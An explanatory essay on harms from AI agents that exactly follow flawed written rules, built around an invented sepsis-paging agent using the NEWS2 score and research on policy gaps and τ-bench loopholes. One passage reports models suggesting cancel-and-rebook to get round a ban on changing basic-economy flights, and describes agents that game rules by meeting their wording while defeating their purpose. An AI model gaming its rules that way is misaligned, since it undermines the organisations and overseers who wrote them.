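# Harms from AI systems that faithfully execute flawed operational rules

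## Rules, warning scores and the agents that carry them out

An operational rule is a written instruction that maps stated inputs to an action, such as "if the score is 5 or more, call the doctor". Hospitals, banks and public offices run much of their daily work on such rules. Until recently people carried them out, sometimes using a computer for the arithmetic. Organisations now also give them to AI systems, which can apply a rule at any hour and to every case. If the rule is flawed, a system can cause harm by following it exactly. Discussions of AI safety more often concern systems that make mistakes, exploit loopholes in their instructions or pursue goals nobody gave them.

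A rule of this kind has inputs, a threshold, and an action it prescribes once a case crosses that threshold, and any of the three can be wrong. Suppose a ward tells its nurses to give paracetamol to every patient whose temperature passes 38°C. Temperature is the only input, so the rule treats a patient with liver failure, for whom the drug is risky, like everybody else. The threshold may be too low, so that nurses medicate dozens of people who would have been comfortable without the drug. The action may also be wrong, because a fever can be the first sign of a dangerous infection, in which case the patient needs to see a doctor more than they need paracetamol. The parts also affect one another. For example, a lower threshold can partly make up for a missing input, but it causes more false alarms.

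### Sepsis and the case for speed

Clinicians have studied such rules most closely in dangerous infections. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection runs out of control and damages its own organs. The GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, in *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (2025), estimated 166 million cases and 21.4 million related deaths worldwide in 2021, or 31.5% of all deaths that year. Deaths had fallen until 2019 and then surged, so 2021 was an unusually bad year. The early signs are easy to miss. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, warns in *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2025) that patients may simply feel very unwell and may not have a high temperature.

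Treatment for sepsis starts with antibiotics and often fluids. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), whose international panel writes guidelines for sepsis care, recommends giving antimicrobial drugs immediately, ideally within an hour of recognition, for probable sepsis and for septic shock, the deadliest form, in which blood pressure typically collapses. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, the panel suggests a rapid investigation first, with treatment within three hours if the concern persists. It rates the certainty of the evidence for all these time limits as very low. *Recent advances in early screening and diagnosis of sepsis* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 7.6% rise in mortality for each hour of delay, but such figures usually come from comparing patients treated sooner with patients treated later, who may differ in other ways, so the exact effect of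 each hour's delay is uncertain. Few clinicians would choose to wait, which makes it important to notice the illness early.

### How a warning score adds up

Nurses measure patients' vital signs several times a day. An early warning score gives each measurement points according to how far it is from normal, and the total determines how urgently someone should come. The standard version in Britain is the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, launched in 2012 and revised in 2017 as NEWS2. Before 2012, hospitals used different scores, and staff had to learn a new one each time they moved. NICE recommends NEWS2 for suspected sepsis in acute hospitals and ambulances, and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign includes it among its preferred screening tools. But NEWS2 measures acute illness in general, so a patient with internal bleeding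 can score as high as one with an infection.

The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) favours a total score over a set of single alarms because serious illness rarely disturbs only one vital sign. A patient can reach 12 points, and be in great danger, without a single extreme reading. The original developers set the points partly by judgement, reviewing the weightings in existing scores and adjusting them according to their clinical opinion.

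The table gives the NEWS2 bands. Its last two columns give the readings and points for an invented patient, a 71-year-old man four days after bowel surgery.

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | His reading | His points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less | 95 | 1 |
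| Air or extra oxygen | Air | – | Oxygen | – | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more | 112 | 0 |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused, or not fully awake | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 37.9 | 0 |
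| Total | | | | | | 4 |

(The oxygen line has a second version for patients with a kind of respiratory failure in which too much oxygen is dangerous.)

His fast breathing scores 2 points. His oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's oxygen-carrying capacity in use, is slightly low and adds 1, and his pulse adds another. He needs no extra oxygen and is fully alert, so neither adds points. His blood pressure and temperature also score zero, but both are close to the thresholds for a point. His total is 4, which is a low score. At 38.1°C he would have 5. If his systolic pressure were also 110 and his pulse 111, he would have 7, which is in the highest category of alarm. Together, these changes amount to two tenths of a degree, two millimetres of mercury and seven heartbeats a minute.

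The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) lists the response to each score. At 5, the nurse should immediately inform the medical team and request an urgent assessment by a clinician competent with acutely ill patients, and staff should repeat the observations at least hourly. At 7, the patient needs continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills, including someone who can manage a failing airway. The team also considers a move to a high-dependency or intensive care unit. If doctors suspect infection, the score also determines how soon they should give antibiotics. NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis* calls for intravenous antibiotics within an hour of calculating the score for patients at high risk, generally those who score 7 or more. For patients at moderate risk, who score 5 or 6, it allows up to three hours so that clinicians can look for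 a more specific diagnosis.

A total of 4 also requires a response from a registered nurse, who must assess the patient and decide whether to watch him more closely or call for help. The next observations are due within four to six hours. If any single measurement scores 3, the medical team reviews the patient even when the total is low. The Royal College of Physicians also says that staff who are worried about a patient should call for help whatever the score.

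### Counting the alarms

The Royal College of Physicians' developers chose a threshold of 5 because they thought an oversensitive system would overwhelm hospitals and lose the trust of their staff, while an insensitive one would miss the chance for early treatment. The workload is heavy even at the chosen thresholds. The College estimates that in a typical large British hospital, about 20% of all sets of observations may reach 5 and about 10% may reach 7.

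We can compare the two kinds of error using a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 40 of whom have sepsis, and a rule that raises an alarm when a patient's score exceeds a threshold.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 192 | 222 |
| No alarm | 10 | 768 | 778 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases the rule flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of non-cases it does not flag, here 768 of 960, or 80%. These numbers are invented but realistic. Zhou and colleagues quote a sensitivity of 73.1% and a specificity of 81.6% for NEWS2, from a cohort of more than 221,000 patients.

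Those percentages look respectable, yet a doctor who answers an alarm will usually find no sepsis. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true cases, is 30 out of 222, or 13.5%. The reason is the rarity of the condition. A small share of a large healthy group outnumbers a large share of a small sick one. With prevalence standing for the proportion of patients who have the condition, the general formula is:

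positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The proportion of the rule's alarms that are correct depends on how common sepsis is among the patients. If 200 of the 1,000 had sepsis, the rule would produce 150 true alarms and 160 false ones, so nearly half would be correct. If only 20 had it, 15 of 211 alarms would be correct, or about 7%. The same rule can therefore work well in one department and exhaust the staff of another. Woolfe Loftus, Smith and Aitken (2025), in *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*, cite a Dutch higher-care unit where early warning scores gave 19 false alarms for every real deterioration, a positive predictive value of 5%.

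Researchers often summarize a score's performance with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhou and colleagues report 0.77 for NEWS2 in the same cohort. The AUROC is useful for comparing scores, but two hospitals can have the same AUROC and very different numbers of false alarms, and it does not show whether 5 is the right threshold for acting.

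Staff notice the 192 false alarms because somebody has to answer them. The ten patients with sepsis and no alarm are harder to spot among the 768 patients without sepsis who also triggered no alarm. A low score makes a bad outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out. In figures that the Royal College of Physicians reproduces for 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, 27.6% of those with a first score of 9 or more died within 30 days, compared with 5.5% of those who scored 4 or less.

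### From alert to agent

Woolfe Loftus and colleagues describe hospitals' rapid response systems as having two parts, one that detects deterioration and calls for help, and one that provides the help. That help is often a rapid response team, a group of clinicians specially trained to care for patients who are getting worse. For years, software has assisted with detection by adding up the points in a patient's warning score and showing an alert on a screen, but a person must then act on the alert. Nurses can check on the patient when they see an alert, and they can call the team even if there isn't one.

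Nurses also often depart from the protocol. In one ethnographic study that Woolfe Loftus and colleagues cite, 42% of nursing staff's behaviours in the detecting half did not follow it. Staff measured breathing inaccurately, recorded observations late, and chose which patients to escalate. Much of this is error, but some of the choices about escalation may reflect judgement where the chart has a gap. A system that always does what the chart prescribes would remove both the errors and the judgement.

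An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. Most agents run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. The model can only produce text by itself, so the developer connects it to ordinary software that provides tools. In a hospital, one tool might fetch the latest observations, another might open the nursing notes, and a third might send a page. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model selects its next step. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

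The deployer (the organisation that uses the agent) can give it rules in several ways. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any case. Longer rules tend to go in a policy document, which the agent either receives whole or searches when needed. Both are prose, so the model has to interpret them and may do so badly. A coded check is conventional software between the agent and its tools. It might block every page for a patient whose warning score totals less than 5, whatever the model has written.

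A hospital's system prompt might tell an agent to calculate NEWS2 from every new set of observations, page the rapid response team if the total is 5 or more, and do nothing if it is lower. A manager could write this rule in good faith, because it is short, easy to audit, and spares a busy team calls about patients who are only mildly unwell. But it is cruder than the published protocol. It calls the specialist team at 5, whereas the Royal College of Physicians would first send a clinician competent with acutely ill patients and reserve the critical-care team for totals of 7 or more. It also omits the nurse's assessment for totals below 5 and the review for a score of 3 on any single measurement. If a patient became confused overnight while every other reading stayed normal, the total would be 3 and the agent would not page anyone.

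For the man with a total of 4, the agent again fetches the seven readings, adds them correctly and sends no page, because 4 is below the threshold of 5. Unlike older alert software, it can also open the nursing notes, where an entry from an hour earlier records that his legs look mottled and that he has passed no urine since the previous evening. NEWS2 doesn't include either observation. NICE advises clinicians to consider rating the risk of a patient with mottled skin above what the score suggests, but the hospital included nothing like this in the agent's instruction. By morning the man is in intensive care with septic shock. An inspector who compares the agent's log with its instruction will find every step correct, even though he came to harm.

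## What makes a rule wrong rather than badly followed

An inspector can check the ward agent's log against its instruction to see whether the agent did as the hospital told it. To judge whether the instruction itself was right, she needs something to compare it with. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes this second comparison precise with a definition borrowed from access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what to which records.

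### The specified policy and the required policy

In this account, a policy is a function that takes a state and an action and returns either "permit" or "deny". A state is everything about the situation that bears on whether the agent may act, such as the database records, the conversation so far and the system's settings. An action is a particular use of a tool, such as cancelling a specific reservation with a refund.

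Two such policies apply to every agent. The specified policy is what its written documents, system prompt and business rules amount to. The required policy expresses what the organisation truly needs, which for Choi and colleagues can include its actual business logic, the regulations it must obey and the satisfaction of its users. With σ for a state and *a* for an action, they define the gap between the two policies as:

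gap = {(σ, *a*) : specified(σ, *a*) ≠ required(σ, *a*)}

The gap is the set of state-action pairs on which the two policies differ. If this set is empty, an agent that follows the written rules will always behave correctly.

A hospital rule usually orders an action rather than permitting it, so we also have to count "send no page" as an action. For the man with a total score of 4, mottled legs and no urine since the previous evening, the specified policy permits sending no page and forbids sending one. The required policy does the reverse, so his case adds two pairs of case and action to the gap between the policies.

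Choi and colleagues distinguish execution failures from alignment failures. In an execution failure, the agent breaks the written rule, perhaps because it overlooked a clause or planned its steps badly. In an alignment failure, the agent follows the written rule but violates the required policy. ("Alignment" has a much broader meaning elsewhere in AI safety.) The man's case was an alignment failure caused by a specification error, which is a fault in the rule itself. An execution failure could even have helped him if a nurse had misread the chart and called the team for a total of 4, against the rule.

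Choi and colleagues looked for real gaps using τ-bench, a test in which a language-model agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. They examined the tasks that four leading models consistently failed and picked those in which the written policy seemed at fault. The gaps fell into three classes. The last column of the table adds an invented ward rule with the same structure.

| Class of gap | Written rule | What the test's answer required | Ward counterpart |
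|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope: the agent takes a few examples for a complete list | Travel insurance gives a refund for cancellations on health or weather grounds | A refund for other unforeseen reasons too | "Call for signs of poor circulation, such as low blood pressure", which the agent takes to exclude mottled skin |
| Under-specified exception: a general ban lacks a valid exception | A customer may exchange an item for a different version of the same product | An identical replacement for a chair that arrived broken | "Send no page below 5", with no exception for new confusion |
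| Logical contradiction: the rule ties an action to an irrelevant condition | The airline may compensate customers for a delay if they want to change or cancel | Compensation whether or not they want to change anything | "Page at 5 if the patient also has a fever", although sepsis can occur without one |

### Other ways to get a bad result

Other faults can cause the same harm, and rewriting the rule won't fix them. If the man's total had been 5 and the agent had still sent no page, the agent would have disobeyed the rule, or at least made a slip in following it. If a nurse had recorded 20 breaths a minute for a patient who was taking 25, the total would be three points too low and the agent would be applying a sound rule to false data. But if the rule's owner knows that staff often miscount breathing and still lets a decision depend on the count, the rule is faulty. Sometimes nobody is at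 fault. A patient with normal readings and nothing worrying in his notes can die overnight of a blood clot that no competent doctor would have suspected. Calling that a specification error would mean judging the rule by information that nobody had.

Specification gaming is closer to the ward case, because in both the agent follows the letter of the rule. An agent that games a rule finds a way to satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) describes a borderline example from τ-bench, whose airline policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket. All three models that Cao tested raised with a customer the option of cancelling the booking and making a new one. The policy's wording may permit both steps, but together they amount to the kind of change it was meant to forbid. The ward agent was not looking for a way around its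 instruction, and it would have sent the page if the instruction had told it to. Better wording can help in both cases, but an agent inclined to game its rules will then look for another loophole.

Ambiguous wording, the subject of Cao's audit, is harder to separate from specification error. Cao uses "policy loophole" to mean a place where the text is unclear, contradictory or incomplete, so that a competent agent could justify more than one action. The term does not imply exploitation. Before looking at how any agent had behaved, Cao read the airline and shop policies clause by clause, checking whether each clause covered the situation, dealt with edge cases and combined clearly with other clauses, and whether it rested on an unstated assumption. Cao found 17 loopholes this way, 15 of them in the airline policy.

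Cao then examined 1,968 runs by three models. Loopholes affected seven of the 50 airline tasks, and on those the models succeeded 37% of the time on average, compared with 51% on the others. Models also gave less consistent results when they repeated one of these tasks. In the shop, loopholes affected no tasks, because the software rejected the doubtful actions whichever way the agent read the policy. The airline policy lets the agent offer a certificate for a delay "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5 took this to mean it had to change the booking first. It changed the flights, issued a certificate for exactly the expected $150, and failed the task because the flights were unchanged in the answer key.

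When a rule has two defensible readings, there is no single specified policy to compare with the required one. The agent has to choose a reading, and it may choose badly. "Page if the total is 5 or more" has only one reading, so even a careful reader would have sent no page for the man with a total of 4. By this standard, Choi and colleagues' ambiguous-scope class fits awkwardly in their list. The wording is unclear if "health or weather" can reasonably stand for a wider group of reasons. Otherwise, the written rule is clear and possibly wrong.

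*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) also distinguishes ambiguity, where a word has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where a single meaning has no clear boundary. "Harmful" can mean physical or emotional harm, while "tall" has one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. An instruction to page for "unstable" patients would probably be both ambiguous and vague. Numbers remove much of this uncertainty, which is one reason managers like them, but a precise rule can still be wrong.

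### Why every rule has misfits

Under Choi and colleagues' definition, a single disagreement between the two policies makes a gap, so practically every rule has one. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains why in his book *Playing by the Rules* and, more briefly, in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991). A rule serves its purpose by generalising about a class of cases. A minimum driving age of 16, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. The law uses age as a stand-in for responsibility because age is easier to check, so it bars some careful 15-year-olds and admits some reckless 17-year-olds.

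Schauer calls a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases its purpose does not, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases its purpose does cover. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule is over-inclusive when it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive when it lets in a bear. Careful drafting reduces both problems but can't remove them, because even when a rule seems to fit its purpose perfectly, a case may arise that nobody could have imagined.

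Schauer argues that someone who departs from a rule in every such case has only a rule of thumb. A rule in his sense is "entrenched", meaning that it gives people a reason to act as it prescribes even where the result goes against the rule's own purpose. DeCew (1994), in a review of *Playing By the Rules*, reports that Schauer does not regard over- and under-inclusive rules as defective. A counterexample only raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

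Schauer gives two main reasons for putting up with a rule's bad results. The first is that people who are free to depart from a rule also make mistakes, through bias, ignorance or confusion, and those mistakes may do more harm than following the rule where it fits badly. The second concerns who has the authority to change a rule. A police officer may be right that tapping a suspect's phone without a court order would do good in one case, but it doesn't follow that police officers should have the power to add exceptions to wiretap law. A society can give the jobs of applying a rule and revising it to different people.

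Many people do not separate a rule's text from its purpose as sharply as Schauer does. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people whether characters in short stories had broken a rule. In some stories the text and the purpose conflicted, as when a blind man brings his trained guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs. Both text and purpose influenced people's answers and those of four language models, even for stories written after the models' training data ended. So some readers would say that the man with the guide dog has not broken the rule. For them the rule is fine, and a doorman who turns him away has misapplied it. When a rule uses everyday words like "dog", people can disagree about whether the rule is wrong or the person applying it is too literal, but a numerical threshold like "5 or more" leaves much less room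 for that disagreement.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves whoever later judges the conduct to decide what is allowed, while a rule, such as "drive no faster than 55 miles an hour", settles this in advance. Kaplow argues that rules typically cost more to create, and that standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to obey the law if they can cheaply find out what it requires.

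A small calculation with invented figures shows what this implies for a hospital. Suppose a rule takes *F* more hours to write than a standard does, and saves *t* hours of judgement each time someone applies it. Over *n* cases it pays for itself if *n* × *t* is greater than *F*. If writing it takes 200 extra hours and each use saves three minutes, it breaks even after 4,000 cases, which a large hospital might reach in a day or two of routine observations. But misfits have a cost as well. Let *m* be the average harm per case that the rule causes beyond the harm that people's own mistakes would have caused, expressed in the same units. The condition becomes:

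*n* × (*t* − *m*) > *F*

If *m* is greater than *t*, the rule never produces a net benefit, and it does more damage the more the hospital uses it.

Kaplow also separates two choices that people tend to confuse. One is whether to settle a command's content before or after people act, and the other is how detailed to make it. *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), his later encyclopedia entry, repeats the point. A rule can be complex and a standard simple. The hospital therefore had more options than a bare threshold or a doctor's judgement, since it could have added mottled skin and low urine output to the instruction and still had a rule. For human staff, every added input is one more thing to remember and look up. An agent that can already open the nursing notes avoids much of that effort, so the need for simplicity is a weaker excuse for a crude rule than it used to be, although somebody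 still has to write, test and audit the longer version.

### From misfit to error

A rule can fail to fit some cases without being wrong. The Royal College of Physicians, for example, chose a threshold of 5 to keep the number of alarms manageable. It accepted that some patients below it would need help, and it left nurses free to call for help anyway.

What the owner accepted, or would have accepted, has to be part of the definition. A rule contains a specification error if it produces misfits that its owner did not knowingly accept, and would not accept after learning how often they occur, how much harm they do and what a better rule would cost. This takes more than the set of pairs in Choi and colleagues' gap, because a set does not show which of its members matter. A gap with a thousand rare and trivial cases may be tolerable, and a gap with one common and deadly case is not. The owner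 needs an estimate of the total:

expected cost of misfits = sum over all misfits of (frequency × harm)

and has to compare it with the same total for the best alternative rule, plus whatever more that alternative would cost to run.

The ward manager wanted to spare a busy team and was willing to miss some mildly ill patients to do so. He never considered that the agent could read about a patient's skin and urine in the notes. He would presumably change the instruction once somebody pointed this out, since the change is easy and the harm is serious, so the instruction contains an error. If he had instead tested the notes and left them out because they set off hundreds of useless pages for each patient helped, this would be an accepted misfit. The agent's log and the patient's outcome would be the same in both cases, so an inspector could tell them apart only if the hospital had recorded its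 reasons.

A rule can be bad even if its owner accepts it. A hospital that knowingly let patients die to avoid paging staff a few more times would have no specification error by this definition, because it would be getting the results it wanted. Its aims would be wrong, and the law and professional standards exist partly to deal with such aims.

### Three hard cases

The man on the ward missed the threshold by one point. That alone doesn't show that the rule was wrong, because every threshold leaves somebody just below it. If the hospital lowered the threshold to 4, a patient with a 3 would be in his position. Whether the rule is wrong depends on how patients with a total of 4 fare as a group, and on whether information the rule ignores could identify the ones in danger, as it could in his case.

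Schauer discusses a different kind of near miss, the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Locke*. A statute required people to file a document "before December 31", and the Court held plaintiffs who filed on December 31 to the literal deadline. Schauer considers the clause obviously misdrafted, and it is hard to think of a reason for a year-end deadline to exclude the last day of the year. The threshold itself was wrong for everyone who filed on that day, and the legislators would very likely have corrected it if anyone had asked them in time.

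A rule can also become wrong while its text stays the same. If an emergency department adopts a sepsis rule when sepsis is common among its patients, and some years later sees many more people with minor complaints, a much smaller share of the alarms will be correct, even if the rule's sensitivity and specificity hold steady. Paging a specialist team for every alarm may have been right at first and may now waste the team's time. In that case the required policy has changed while the specified policy has stayed the same. A specification error can therefore begin after a rule is adopted, and an owner who has stopped counting the alarms won't notice when it does.

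The most difficult case is a rule whose owners disagree about what it is for. Suppose the critical-care team supports "page at 5" because it protects the team's time, and the ward nurses support it because it brings help early. Both groups could accept the rule while nurses were free to call whenever they were worried. An agent without that freedom forces them to choose between the two purposes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues list this among the harms of handing open questions to models, which makes policymakers who had been pursuing several goals at once pick a single explicit one.

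Until someone with authority chooses the rule's purpose, the ward has two required policies and two gaps. The gaps can overlap, and where both sides agree that the rule prescribes the wrong action, the ward can fix it without settling its purpose first. The case of the man with mottled legs very likely falls in the overlap, since the critical-care team would also rather have seen him in the evening than in septic shock the next morning.

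### Who decides what was required?

All of this assumes that somebody knows the required policy. In their experiments, Choi and colleagues took it from τ-bench's answer key. Where the key contradicted the written policy, they treated the key as what the airline or shop really needed. Researchers at Princeton University looked at the same kind of contradiction and concluded that the key was wrong. Their cleaned version of the airline test, described on their page *Benchmark*, keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. They removed some tasks because the answers contradict the policy, for example by issuing certificates without the required preconditions.

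Cao disputes all three examples in the table above, arguing that the insurance answer is inadmissible under any reading of the policy, that exchanging a broken item for an identical one involves no real ambiguity, and that the compensation clause has two defensible readings. By March 2026 Sierra, which maintains the test, had removed the certificate from the correct answer to the compensation task and scripted the customer to refuse any change or cancellation, though the airline's written policy stayed the same. An agent that withheld the certificate was "compliant but wrong" under the old answer key and right under the new one.

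Judging one case at a time can also produce contradictions. The same policy lets customers with basic-economy tickets upgrade their cabin but does not specify whether they may then change their flights as other customers can. Sierra's revised answers allow a flight change after an upgrade in one task, where the customer asks for it, but rule it out in another, where the customer refuses to upgrade. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both cases.

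This supports an objection to the very idea of a specification error. If people learn what a rule required only after something has gone wrong, then "the rule was wrong" may just be what they say about any rule after a bad outcome. Even after a failure, it can take several attempts to work out what the rule required. In one case that Choi and colleagues trace, an agent wrongly refused an insurance refund, and a correction broadened its understanding of the rule. The broader version then led it to allow a cancellation it should have refused, so it needed a second correction.

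The objection is weaker where a standard already existed. NICE's advice on mottled skin and the Royal College of Physicians' rule for single measurements that score 3 were both in print, so an inspector could have compared the hospital's instruction with them on the day the manager wrote it. Reading a rule closely can also reveal flaws early, as Cao's audit did before any agent had acted, although 12 of the 17 loopholes it found had not affected any task. Where no standard exists, the rule's owner can ask reviewers to judge the case from what was in the record at the time, without telling them what happened to the patient. If they agree that the team should have come, they are not merely reacting to the death.

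All these checks miss some cases because nobody had imagined them and no guidance covered them. The first time such a case occurs, the rule doesn't fit it, but the owner couldn't reasonably have known. An owner who has heard about the case and leaves the rule unchanged has chosen to do so.

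## Why a rule that omits a predictor fails in predictable ways

A careful reader of a rule's list of inputs can foresee many of the cases it won't fit, though not all. If the list omits a sign that matters, the rule will tend to go wrong for patients who have that sign. A hospital that has estimated these patients' risk and the harm each kind of error does can calculate the expected harm before an agent handles any cases.

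### The risk at which acting pays

Suppose that missing a sick patient does as much harm as nine false alarms, and count all costs in false alarms. Let *p* be a patient's risk. If nobody acts, the expected cost is 9*p*, because the patient is sick with probability *p* and a miss costs 9. If somebody acts, the expected cost is 1 − *p*, the probability that the alarm is false. Acting is cheaper when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when

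*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%

Doctors use thresholds like this. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one. A common recommendation is to choose the extensive operation when the risk is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless ones for each patient who has cancer. That number is a judgement, and clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% (up to 19 needless operations per cancer) to 40% (up to 1.5).

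### A thousand patients with the same score

Let *x* stand for the rule's inputs and *z* for an omitted predictor, that is, information that would change the estimated risk or the best action but is not among the inputs. The true risk, *p*(*x*, *z*), depends on both. Since the rule has no access to *z*, it has to prescribe the same action for everyone with the same *x*, and the most accurate risk it can assign them is their average:

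average risk at *x* = E[*p*(*x*, *z*) given *x*]

where E means the average over all patients who share those inputs.

Suppose 1,000 patients have warning scores just below the trigger, like the man with a total of 4. In this invented example, 900 of them have a 2% risk of sepsis. The other 100 have a sign that the score leaves out, such as mottled skin, and their risk is 20%. The first group would contain 18 cases and the second 20, so the average risk is 3.8%. That is well below 10%, and the rule is to leave all of them alone.

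| Policy | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate nobody | 38 | 0 | 38 × 9 = 342 |
| Escalate everybody | 0 | 962 | 962 |
| Escalate only the 100 with the sign | 18 | 80 | 18 × 9 + 80 = 242 |

A hospital that checked the rule's estimate against its records would find no error, because it expected 38 cases and had 38. Yet 20 of those patients were in a group that staff should have escalated. Escalating that group would have caused 80 false alarms and avoided 180 units of harm.

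Lowering the threshold in response to the 20 missed patients can't help much, because all 1,000 patients have the same score and any threshold puts them on the same side. The manager can escalate nobody or everybody, the first two rows of the table, but can't escalate only the 100 patients with the sign, the third row. Giving misses more weight doesn't change that. If a miss counted as much as 30 false alarms, the total harm, measured in false alarms, would be 1,140 for escalating nobody, 962 for escalating everybody and 620 for escalating only the 100. The manager would then do better to escalate everybody, which would replace the misses with needless alarms, 882 of them among the patients without the sign.

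Omitting a predictor does this kind of damage only if the predictor would move some patients across the threshold for acting. In the example, the sign makes no difference if a miss is less than 4 times as bad as a false alarm, because it is then best to leave both groups alone. It also makes no difference if a miss is more than 49 times as bad, because it is then best to escalate both. Similarly, a sign that separates patients at 1% risk from patients at 5% risk is predictive, but it doesn't change the decisions of someone who acts at 10%.

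We can write the loss as a formula. At risk *p*, the cheaper of the two actions costs *L*(*p*), the smaller of 9*p* and 1 − *p*. Leaving out *z* therefore costs, per patient:

*L*(average risk) − average of *L*(*p*) = 0.342 − 0.242 = 0.1

This difference is never negative, because *L* rises and then falls without ever curving upward. Extra information that is accurate and free can't make the best decision worse on average.

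In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for models that output probabilities. They split the loss from imperfect probabilities into two parts. The calibration part arises when the predicted probabilities are wrong on average, for instance when 8% of the patients with a predicted risk of 4% turn out to be sick. Correcting the probabilities removes this loss, and moving the threshold often does too. The grouping part arises when people with the same predicted probability have different true risks, and no threshold on that prediction can remove it. A related proof in *Beyond calibration* (2022) shows that even perfect recalibration leaves these differences in true risk as large as before.

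Perez-Lebel and colleagues mainly consider models that received the relevant information but failed to use it. The arithmetic is the same when the information never reached the model, but the remedy is different because more training can't extract what isn't in the data. They also derive the minimum harm that a given spread of risks can cause. For the 1,000 patients, that minimum is 5.6 false alarms, far below the actual 100. A hospital has to look at the groups themselves, because the spread alone doesn't determine how many people are on the wrong side of the threshold.

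Van Calster and colleagues describe a way to do that. The usual check takes everyone with a predicted risk of, say, 4% and tests whether about 4% of them had the disease. The rule in the example would pass. A stricter standard requires the prediction to be right for every combination of the model's inputs, but they consider this practically unachievable. An intermediate option is to repeat the usual check within subgroups, including subgroups defined by something the model doesn't use. Splitting the 1,000 patients by mottled skin would reveal risks of 2% and 20% where the rule predicted 3.8%, but only if someone had recorded which patients had mottled skin.

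### Information about the risk and information about the treatment

So far the missing sign has changed the patient's risk, but a rule can also omit something that changes the effect of the action it prescribes. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, illustrate the difference with two decisions. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because an umbrella works the same way whenever it rains and has no effect on the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know whether this patient will do better with it than without it, and a forecast of how sick the patient will get doesn't show that.

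In their notation, *Y*(0) is a person's outcome without the intervention and *Y*(1) is the outcome with it. A risk score estimates the average of *Y*(0) for people with inputs *x*. The benefit of acting is the average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), which can be unrelated to the risk score.

Another invented example shows why accuracy statistics miss this. Suppose that 1,000 patients each have a 20% chance of dying without treatment. Treatment lowers that chance to 10% for 800 of them, but raises it to 30% for the other 200, who have a feature that the rule omits. If doctors treat nobody, 200 patients die. If they treat everybody, 140 die, 80 in the larger group and 60 in the smaller. If they treat only the 800, 120 die. A rule that prescribes treatment to everyone above a 10% risk therefore causes 20 avoidable deaths. But adding the feature to the risk score would not change its sensitivity, specificity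 or AUROC, because all 1,000 patients have the same risk without treatment.

Training a new score on historical records can make matters worse. If the hospital has been treating everybody, its data will show patients with the feature dying at 30% and the others at 10%. The feature will therefore predict death very well, and the new score will give these patients priority for the treatment that harms them. Liu and colleagues warn more generally that a model trained on past outcomes reflects the effects of past decisions, and that its predictions may fail when those decisions change.

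In the United States, unemployment insurance officials scored claimants from 1 to 20 by how long they would probably stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. One state's model used more information than the others and predicted better. But researchers who evaluated it found that a claimant's predicted time on benefits was in general unrelated to how much the services helped. The better forecast therefore did not help officials find the people who would gain the most, though they might still have had a good reason to serve the worst-off first.

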